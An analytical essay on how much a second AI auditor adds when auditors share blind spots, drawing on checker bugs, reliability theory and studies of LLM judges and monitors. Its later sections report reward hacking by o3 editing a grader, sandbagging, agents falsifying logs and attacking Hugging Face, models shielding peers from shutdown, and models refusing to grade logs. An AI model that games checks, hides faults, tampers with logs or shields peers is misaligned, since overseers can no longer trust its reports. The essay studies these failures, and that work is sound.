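Lean can export a finished proof to a file for a separately written program to check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is small enough for other developers to write their own version. The main outside checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. For proofs that may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend comparator, which checks that a submission proves the intended theorem and uses only permitted axioms. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems accepts only solutions that pass comparator. The bug Hulin found did not affect comparator, but the one Kumar exploited did, because comparator also uses the official kernel.

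The table compares how the two other checkers fared with four of the bugs in the official kernel or its runtime system.

| Bug in 2026 | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on nested data types (July) | Did not have this bug, but an older version accepted the false proof because of another | Had the bug |
| Stored comparisons that made answers depend on the order of earlier questions (September) | Rejected both false proofs | Stores comparisons in a similar way |
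| Missing check on whether an expression is a statement or data (September) | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the bug |
| Overflow of a memory counter (September) | Not affected | Uses the same runtime system |

Kumar's false disproof had to exploit two unrelated bugs to pass both the official kernel and nanoda. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation. The official kernel failed to inspect one expression, and Kumar's proof put something there that an older version of nanoda wrongly accepted. A developer had fixed the nanoda bug a week before anyone reported the kernel bug, so a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. The developers conclude that independent checking still works, as long as users keep both checkers up to date.

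Lean4Lean would not have helped, because Carneiro had copied its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel and had not yet verified that part. Lean's test page for checkers describes Lean4Lean as "not really an independent implementation". In that page's tests, a newer version rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but also 7 of the 150 valid ones.

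## How much a second auditor of the same kind adds

Two AI auditors can share a blind spot, just as Lean4Lean and Lean's official kernel shared a bug. If two auditors from one model family overlook the same faults, the second adds little to the first. How much it adds depends on how often each auditor misses a fault and how much their misses overlap, not on their proof power.

### When both auditors miss a fault

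Suppose two auditors look for the same faults, and that the first misses a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. The correlation ρ between their misses is 0 if a miss by one is no guide to a miss by the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* derives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, and it applies equally to two auditors that miss the same fault:

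P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share of faults both auditors would miss by chance, and the second is the excess due to correlation. If each auditor misses 10% of faults, the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation ρ | Faults both miss | Share of the first auditor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

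*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) infers the middle value from a panel of nine language models acting as judges.

Correlation matters more when misses are rare. If each auditor misses one fault in 1,000, two independent auditors would both miss one in a million. With a correlation of 0.44, they would both miss about one in 2,300, which is more than 400 times as many. Multiplying two small error rates can therefore greatly understate how often both auditors miss a fault.

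The second auditor with the lowest correlation to the first is not always the best choice, because it may also be less accurate. Suppose the first auditor misses 10% of faults, and the alternative to a similar partner misses 40% but has a correlation of only 0.1 with the first. Together they would miss 5.5% of faults, slightly more than the similar pair. A very accurate second auditor helps whatever the correlation, because a pair can never miss more faults than its better member misses alone.

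The formula leaves out false alarms. If each auditor wrongly flags 5% of clean logs, independently of the other, and people investigate every log that either one flags, they will investigate almost 10% of the clean logs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone used language models as auditors. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority's answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write. The original calculations were based on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

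Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss their work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Before accepting a program, the researchers ran 200 random tests on it. They used a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a carefully tested reference program's.

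Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Even a modest correlation between two programs' failures can make them fail together far more often than chance would predict. In one pair, a program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice. They failed together 325 times, with a correlation of only about 0.22.

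About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding then caused wrong answers in borderline cases. Several students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for only one of the two possible angles, 0° and 180°. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding, not the specification. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

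These programmers had different backgrounds and shared no code, yet their programs' failures were correlated, so using AI auditors from different companies would not by itself make their misses independent. Extra programs still improved reliability on average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports a further analysis of the same 27 programs, in which groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

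### Some faults are harder than others

A simple theory explains why people who work separately make the same mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers who could all attempt the same task. The difficulty of each input x is measured by θ(x), the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it.

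1. Pick two programs at random. On any given input x, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)².
3. That average equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty.
4. The square of the average is what independence would predict. The variance is zero only if practically all inputs are equally difficult, so otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

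The same reasoning applies to auditors, with faults in place of inputs. Suppose every auditor always catches the same 80% of faults and has an even chance of missing each of the other 20%. Each auditor then misses 10% of all faults, and two auditors both miss a quarter of the hard ones, or 5% of the total. Their misses have a correlation of 0.44, even if the auditors have nothing in common except which faults they find hard.

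When one auditor misses a fault, that is evidence that the fault is hard to find, so the next auditor is more likely to miss it too. In a hypothetical population of programs that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, a majority vote among five would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs were harder than others, it took 17 programs to reach that rate.

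Majority voting can even make auditors more likely to miss a fault. Suppose 60% of auditors would miss a certain fault. A majority vote among three auditors would miss it 65% of the time, and a vote among nine would miss it 73% of the time. If one objection is enough to trigger an investigation, nine auditors would miss the fault only 1% of the time, provided that nothing else links their misses, but they would also raise more false alarms.

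Using different methods may help more than adding people or models. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to programs produced by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each input x then has two difficulties, θ_A(x) for method A and θ_B(x) for method B. The probability that both programs fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

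Two auditors that use different methods can do better than independent ones if the methods tend to miss different faults. Suppose method A has a 50% chance of missing each fault in one fifth of the total, method B has the same chance for each fault in a different fifth, and both catch everything else. Each misses 10% of the faults on average, but they never miss the same fault.

Littlewood and Miller also found that if all methods are equally good and one working program is enough, it is best to spread the programs evenly across the methods. With three methods and five programs, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. There is no similarly simple rule when two out of three programs must be right. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They conclude that engineers must measure how often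 programs fail together.

### Larger panels

The effective number of auditors is a common way to express how much independent information a panel provides. If n auditors each miss a share p of faults and their misses are independent, the variance of their average number of misses per fault is p(1 − p)/n. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A smaller panel of independent auditors would have the same variance if its size were

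n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine auditors and a correlation of 0.44, this gives 9/4.52, or about two. Even an unlimited number would count for only 1/0.44, or about 2.3. Ghanem and Al-Bander worked backwards to 0.44 from the rounded "two" in the title of Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). On that paper's main dataset, the measured average correlation was 0.391 and the effective number was 2.18.

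An effective number of two does not mean that the nine auditors together miss as many faults as two independent ones would. For that, one needs to know why their misses are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering:

1. For each fault, there is a probability γ that something the auditors share, such as their underlying model or the tool that supplies their records, makes all of them miss it.
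2. If this does not happen, each auditor misses the fault independently with probability q.
3. All k auditors therefore miss it with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

As k grows, qᵏ shrinks towards zero but γ stays the same, so adding auditors from the same family never brings the share of missed faults below γ. The audited system can count as one of the k auditors, because it has already failed to notice its own fault.

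If each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44, the model gives a floor of about 4.6% on joint misses, however many auditors of the same family are added. Nearly half of each auditor's misses therefore have a common cause. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, the expected share is roughly 0.5% to 5% for diverse electronic systems. Adding one auditor that missed 10% of faults independently of the first would reduce joint misses to 1%, well below that floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that nobody can achieve such perfect independence.

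They also warn that 4.6% is an upper bound on the floor, not an estimate of it. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the miss rate and the correlation between pairs do not determine how often a larger panel will fail. The same figures fit a model in which each fault has its own difficulty and some are extremely hard to catch, but none is certain to escape every auditor.

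| Auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, common-cause model | All miss, varying-difficulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The nine auditors have an effective number of about two in both of the last two columns, but they miss nearly five times as many faults in one as in the other. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three auditors on known faults to distinguish the models. Even then, a small floor would be hard to detect. Three auditors would all miss 3.33% of faults under a model with a 1% floor, compared with 3.20% under a model with no floor.

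Some floor is plausible for auditors from one family, since a misleading instruction hidden in a document might fool every model in the family. How high the floor is and how much a different family would lower it remain empirical questions.

All these figures are averages over faults that arise by chance, but an attacker can search for cases that every auditor misses, as Kumar did with two Lean checkers. A low rate of joint failure on ordinary cases does not protect against such an attack.

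### Auditors that test one another

A panel might also try to find out which of its own members are faulty. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) studied this problem in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* for machines made of units that test one another. Ahlswede and Aydinian explain in *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks* that the model assumes a healthy unit always reports correctly on the units it tests, while a faulty unit may report anything. The task is then to identify the faulty units from the reports alone.

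If up to t units may be faulty, the units' tests of one another can identify the faulty ones only if there are at least 2t + 1 units. With 2t units, each half could approve its own members and condemn the other half, and nobody could tell which half was faulty. At least t other units must also test each unit. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that these two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other.

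The smallest example has three auditors, at most one of which is faulty. A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A.

| Faulty auditor | A's report on B | B's report on C | C's report on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| A | anything | healthy | faulty |
| B | faulty | anything | healthy |
| C | healthy | faulty | anything |

Each set of reports fits at most one row, so the reports always identify the faulty auditor. No individual auditor has to be trustworthy for this to work. This guarantee for peer audit depends on there being at most one faulty auditor.

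Suppose A and B are both faulty, perhaps because they come from the same model family. A approves B, B condemns C, and C correctly condemns A. These reports fit the last row, so the procedure removes C, the only healthy auditor. If all three have the same blind spot, they may all approve one another, producing the same reports as a healthy ring. The reports cannot show that the limit has been exceeded, so people need evidence from outside the panel that it has not been.

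The assumption that healthy auditors never make mistakes also doesn't hold for language models. Even the strongest auditor in Hall and Thompson's tests missed about a fifth of the sandbagging. A practical version would need repeated tests and could give only a probability that it had found the faulty units.

### Agreeing on a verdict

The ring needs someone trustworthy to collect the reports. Without one, a faulty auditor can also send different reports to different auditors. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed in 1980 that the healthy auditors can then be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3t + 1 auditors in total, where t is the maximum number of faulty ones. The problem is now called Byzantine agreement, after a later paper that described it as a problem of generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan.

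Three auditors are too few if one may be faulty. Suppose A leads the audit and tells B to approve a system, but C tells B that A said to reject it. Either A gave them different instructions or C is misreporting A's, and B cannot tell which.

A fourth auditor, D, solves the problem. A sends an instruction to B, C and D, who tell one another what they received. Each then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If A is faulty, the other three are healthy and report accurately, so they all see the same three versions and make the same choice. If A is healthy and C lies, B and D still have two correct versions each. With digital signatures that nobody can forge, fewer auditors are enough, because C can no longer misreport A's instruction.

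This procedure guarantees agreement but not a correct verdict. If A follows the procedure but has overlooked a fault, the others will adopt A's mistake. If healthy auditors instead start with their own verdicts and all overlook the same fault, a good agreement procedure will preserve their error.

The number of faulty auditors can easily exceed the limit t when faults have a common cause. Take seven auditors that test one another, which is enough to identify up to three faulty ones, and suppose each has a 10% chance of being faulty. If their faults are independent, the chance that more than three are faulty is about 0.3%. If a common cause makes all seven faulty 4.6% of the time, and each auditor's total chance of being faulty is still 10%, the chance that more than three are faulty is at least 4.6%. Increasing the panel to 13 reduces the chance of exceeding the limit to about 0.01% if faults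 are independent, but with the common cause it stays at 4.6% or more.

Limiting how many auditors come from any one family can protect a panel against the failure of that whole family. If people collect the reports of seven auditors, no family should supply more than three. If the auditors must reach agreement among themselves without signatures, the limit is two. These limits are enough only if the remaining auditors are healthy, and auditors from different families may still share faults. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers at two different universities made the same mistakes.

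## What has been measured when AI models audit AI models

Language models from different companies fail on many of the same questions, much as the programs from Virginia and Irvine failed on the same inputs. Critics of peer audit can therefore argue on practical grounds, without a theorem, that an auditor will approve any mistakes it shares with the system it audits. The strength of this objection depends on how much the models' failures overlap, which several groups have measured since 2025.

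### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

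Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers adjusted for company and, where known, architecture and size. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

Raw agreement exaggerates how alike accurate models are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the following measure:

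κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 91% of questions and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Two models that give different wrong answers to the same question count as disagreeing. By this measure too, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, the free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen scored 41%.

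Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without favouritism. A judge that relies on its own answers marks a shared mistake as correct, and it marks a correct answer as wrong if it got that question wrong. In their tests, judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, which is a problem for using a weaker model to audit a stronger one.

A pair of auditors can miss fewer faults even as their errors become more similar. Suppose two models each miss 40% of faults with an error correlation of 0.3, and their successors each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.6. By the joint-miss formula, 23% of faults escape both older models and 6.4% escape both newer ones. But the second auditor adds less in the newer pair, where it catches 36% of the faults the first one misses, compared with 42% in the older pair.

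Both studies also measured how models answer questions, and spotting a fault can be easier than avoiding it, as the check on a matrix product shows. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two accurate models will both appear wrong when the key is wrong.

### Does another model family help?

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested the usual remedy of taking the auditor from a different model family. Fifteen models from five families judged the same claims from five datasets. The researchers read each model's verdict either from its yes-or-no answer or from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise true claims from the model's internal activity. They counted a false agreement whenever two models accepted the same false claim. The table gives the results for two kinds of probe, fitted in different ways.

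| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but it lowered the rate at which both accepted a false claim by only about one percentage point, whereas that rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. About half of all false agreement was what the models' separate error rates would produce by chance, and lowering the correlation does not reduce that half.

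Part of the problem was that two families contained only one model each, and both were less accurate than average. Without them, the correlation still fell across families. False agreement fell by about a point with one probe and not at all with the other. For someone choosing an auditor from these models, accuracy mattered more than family.

Probing the models' internals did not reduce the correlation between their errors either. Probes cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% compared with the models' own answers, but only because the probes were more accurate.

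These figures come from quick verdicts on fixed claims, which the models gave without a chance to reason first. The researchers warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

The same study describes a way to detect some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, and an observer can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

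Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, with these results:

| What both models accept | Number of pairs | Are they wrong? | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the true claim | 90 | No | – |
| Both claims | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the false claim | 4 | Yes | No |

Of every 100 pairs, the models share an error on 10, and the check certifies six of these errors. The other four look exactly like the 90 correct verdicts. Without an answer key, an observer can't rule out that the models were wrong on all 94, so the true rate of shared errors could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. The researchers prove that no method can narrow this range without further assumptions about which claims are true.

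On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes. The check certified between 2% and 11%. It certifies less when models are more consistent, because a consistent model that is wrong accepts only the false claim. A developer who trained models to avoid contradictions could therefore lower the certified figure without reducing shared errors.

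The researchers also trained a classifier to detect false agreements from the internal activity of both models. On familiar datasets, it ranked a false agreement as more suspicious than a correct one 82% of the time. On new datasets this fell to about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary truth probes did better on the familiar datasets, at 90%. Using a stronger auditor was the best way to find the errors that two weak auditors shared.

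### Reviewing documents and code

Reviewers usually have to find faults in a piece of work, which is harder than judging a single claim. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items that Claude Opus 4.6 had most likely written: ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 and three models from other companies. Each of the ten review conditions covered every item three times, for 900 sessions in total.

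A pair of reviews, one by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 56.7% of the errors. Two Claude reviews, each in a fresh session, found 42.7%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The mixed pair did better because its reviews more often found different errors. Both of its reviews caught 41% of the errors the pair found, compared with 52% for the Claude pair.

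This is the clearest evidence in favour of a second auditor from another family, but the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Its advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore be due to GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

The records of the Claude reviews are also weak. Song has no raw output from them and excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

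A smaller test suggests when a model from a different family can help. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that broke the rules of a specialised field and had four AI tools review each piece of code five times. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught it every time. The other three tools never did, and Claude stated the swapped figures as the correct rule.

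Another bug broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as the main diagnosis, and all four tools missed it in all 20 reviews. Tests written from the rules caught every bug, but the comparison was unfair because the person who wrote them knew where the bugs were. Still, a second model can only supply a rule it has learned or been given, and no number of models will find a breach of a company's unpublished policy unless someone gives them the policy.

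Ordinary mistakes were easier to catch. In an earlier round, Claude reviewed code written by Claude that contained five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and caught all five in every run. An auditor can evidently find faults in work by a model from its own family. Each round had only five bugs, too few to give reliable detection rates.

### Do models favour their own work?

A self-audit would be unreliable if models gave their own work higher marks than it deserved. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that they do, and that the preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. Later researchers have tried to find out how much of this preference is bias.

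*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study, found a clear bias in how models rank their own answers. Eight models from four developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. A model's bias is the difference between the rank it gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave that answer. For example, if a model ranks its answer second and the others rank it 3.22 on average, its bias is 1.22 places.

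The average bias was 1.22 places out of eight, and all eight models favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced it.

The comparison keeps the answer the same and changes only the judge, so differences in answer quality do not affect the result. But a model uses the same knowledge and standards to write an answer and to grade it. If it rates a certain drug as the best treatment, it will recommend the drug and then approve of the recommendation. The comparison cannot distinguish this agreement from favouritism.

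Tasks with known answers allow a stricter test. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming, and looked at problems where exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it to the correct one 86% of the time, and these are the errors an audit is meant to catch. Letting judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

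Even these cases may not show favouritism, because a model that cannot solve a problem is likely to be a poor judge of any answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge preferred that one. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, so only the difference of 19 points can be a preference for itself.

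Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. Many small models showed none, and GPT-4 preferred its own inferior news summaries less often than other models' inferior ones. Larger models tended to retain a real bias toward their own outputs. Reasoning before the verdict also no longer helped consistently.

The correction changes the remedy for a missed fault more than the risk of one. A judge that approves its own wrong answer has missed a fault whether the cause is incompetence or bias. If the cause is incompetence, a copy of the same model in a neutral role will do no better, so the developer needs a more capable auditor. If the cause is bias, an equally capable model from elsewhere may be enough.

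### How the auditor meets its own work

A model's judgement can also depend on where in a conversation it sees the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions both when a user presented them in a new conversation and when they appeared as something the model itself had just done. The models tended to rate the actions as safer or more correct in the second case.

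In a test on code repairs, models rating in a new conversation scored a randomly chosen working repair above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when models rated a repair in the same reply in which they wrote it, largely because they gave broken repairs higher ratings. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed a malicious hidden instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak was its own previous action.

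Telling a model that it had written the work had little effect on the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and much weaker when the researchers inserted someone else's work as if it were the model's own. Developers who test a self-audit on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it works.

Starting a new conversation is an easy remedy, and more reasoning was not a reliable substitute. But in Song's study, Claude's reviews in a fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than those in the original session, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, and the difference could easily be chance. The two results are compatible because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of a given action, whereas Song's reviewers had to find the errors first. A model in a fresh session may judge the faults it notices more honestly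 but still overlook the same faults as before.

### Auditing logs of AI agents

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on logs of AI agents at work. The logs came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's human reviewers had labelled a collection of the logs for misbehaviour in 2025. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

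The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward-hacking cases. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest. The model discovered that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every program would pass. Every auditor flagged this log, but o3 had explained the trick in its written reasoning. An agent that kept its plans out of the log would be harder to catch.

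The best auditors caught about 80% of the sandbagging cases, but these cases are somewhat artificial. Researchers produced most of them by telling a model to do badly and then removing the instruction from its reasoning. Nobody knows whether a model that hid its abilities without being told to would leave similar traces.

False alarms limit what such an auditor can do at scale, especially when the behaviour is rare. If the auditor catches 80% of sandbagging and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, about one flag in seven is genuine when one log in 100 contains sandbagging, but only about one in 63 when one log in 1,000 does. In the second case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the flags to be genuine.

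The same auditor can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If it flags 6% of all logs, subtracting its 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 75%, the gap between its catch rate and its false-alarm rate, gives a prevalence of 1.3%. This estimate relies on error rates measured elsewhere and is very sensitive to small changes in them. If the auditor actually raised false alarms on 4% of the new logs, the true prevalence would be 2.6%.

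Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to grade the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have persuaded them, but kept the wording close to METR's so that the results would be comparable. Safety measures can interfere with other audits too. When METR investigated a real hacking incident, filters against cyberattacks hampered its AI analysts until OpenAI switched the filters off.

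### The Hugging Face investigation

That incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for a way to fool the program that scored their tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research could establish in six days at OpenAI.

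The three relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the logs. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly auditing copies of itself. Most of the others ran an unreleased OpenAI model, so in those cases GPT-5.6 Sol was auditing a different model from the same company.

METR warns that the analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, so the researchers could check only a small part. METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

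The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second analyst review the case, and it added to the error by suggesting that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

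In roughly 7% of the logs, agents had also made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR cannot rule out tampering that left no trace. If several auditors read the same falsified log, they may all be misled, even if they come from different model families.

Even so, METR says that without AI, the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Most of the logs would realistically have gone unread.

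### Shared mistakes and deliberate protection

METR also could not rule out that its analysts had lied. It saw no specific case, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. An auditor that hides a known fault is a different problem from one that overlooks it, although both may produce the same favourable report.

Some evidence suggests that models can protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested eight models from several companies. All of them sometimes disobeyed their users to keep another model from being shut down, although nobody had told them to protect it. They did so more often if the other model had been cooperative in the past. In these constructed scenarios, another model's survival was at stake, so the results do not measure how often an auditor would shield a peer in ordinary work.

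The motive is uncertain too. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that models may be copying how humans protect others, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. For an audit, the motive matters less than what triggers the behaviour.

An auditor that shields its peers should be more lenient when it knows that another AI system did the work, or that a bad report would have consequences for that system, whereas an auditor that only shares a blind spot will miss the fault whoever committed it. The self-preference studies provide a little evidence on this. Telling a model that it was judging its own work made little difference in the tests by Khullar and colleagues, and naming the authors slightly reduced the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured. Loyalty to a known author therefore seems a poor explanation for their findings. But no model faced consequences for a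 bad mark in those tests, so we can infer little from them about an audit that could end in a shutdown.

Using an auditor from another company may also protect less against shielding than against shared errors. If models shield other models in general, and not just related ones, a rival company's model might also shield the model it audits.

### An experiment that would decide

The evidence favors the critics who object to treating agreement between two AI auditors as independent confirmation. The auditors' errors overlap heavily, and using auditors from different model families removes only part of the overlap. The defenders are right that auditors with correlated errors can still find many real faults, including faults in the work of their own model family. It is still unknown whether adding different auditors keeps reducing the number of missed faults, or whether all models miss some of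 the same ones.

Existing studies cannot show whether auditors from different model families miss fewer of the same faults than auditors from one family, because they do not separate an auditor's family from its ability. A better experiment would use auditors from at least three families that each catch the same share of faults when working alone. Single-family and mixed panels would then examine the same logs, and the researchers would count the faults that every member of a panel missed. The faults should come from real incidents where possible, because a model that misbehaves on instruction may be unusually easy to catch.

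If mixed panels missed far fewer faults and kept improving with each new family, the defenders would be right that diversity can make up for single auditors' weaknesses. If missed faults levelled off at about the same number for both kinds of panel, the critics' claim that peers share a blind spot would hold in practice. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether the blind spot was growing.

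To test for shielding, the researchers could give every auditor the same log but tell a randomly chosen group that it came from another AI system and that a bad report would lead to that system's shutdown. A lower catch rate in that group would be evidence of shielding, because the faults would be identical.

The experiment would have to be large. If a pair of auditors from one family misses 10% of faults and a mixed pair misses 5%, researchers would need about 430 faults for each pair, in separate sets, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap as small as the one between 9.8% and 8.9%, they would need about 16,000 in each set. Giving both pairs the same faults would reduce these numbers, but probably not to the 150 that Song used.

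## What auditing rules can ask for and what an audit can claim

Regulators and AI companies have to decide which audits to accept before anyone has run experiments large enough to show how much mixed panels help. Critics and defenders of AI auditing would give them different advice.

Critics conclude that a certificate must not be based on a self-audit or an audit by a model from the same family. The theorems support only part of this rule, because they apply equally to audits by a rival company's model. The case against same-family audits depends on measurements of shared errors, in which accuracy sometimes mattered more than family. A rule that required only that the auditor come from a different family could lead a company to replace a strong auditor with a weak one.

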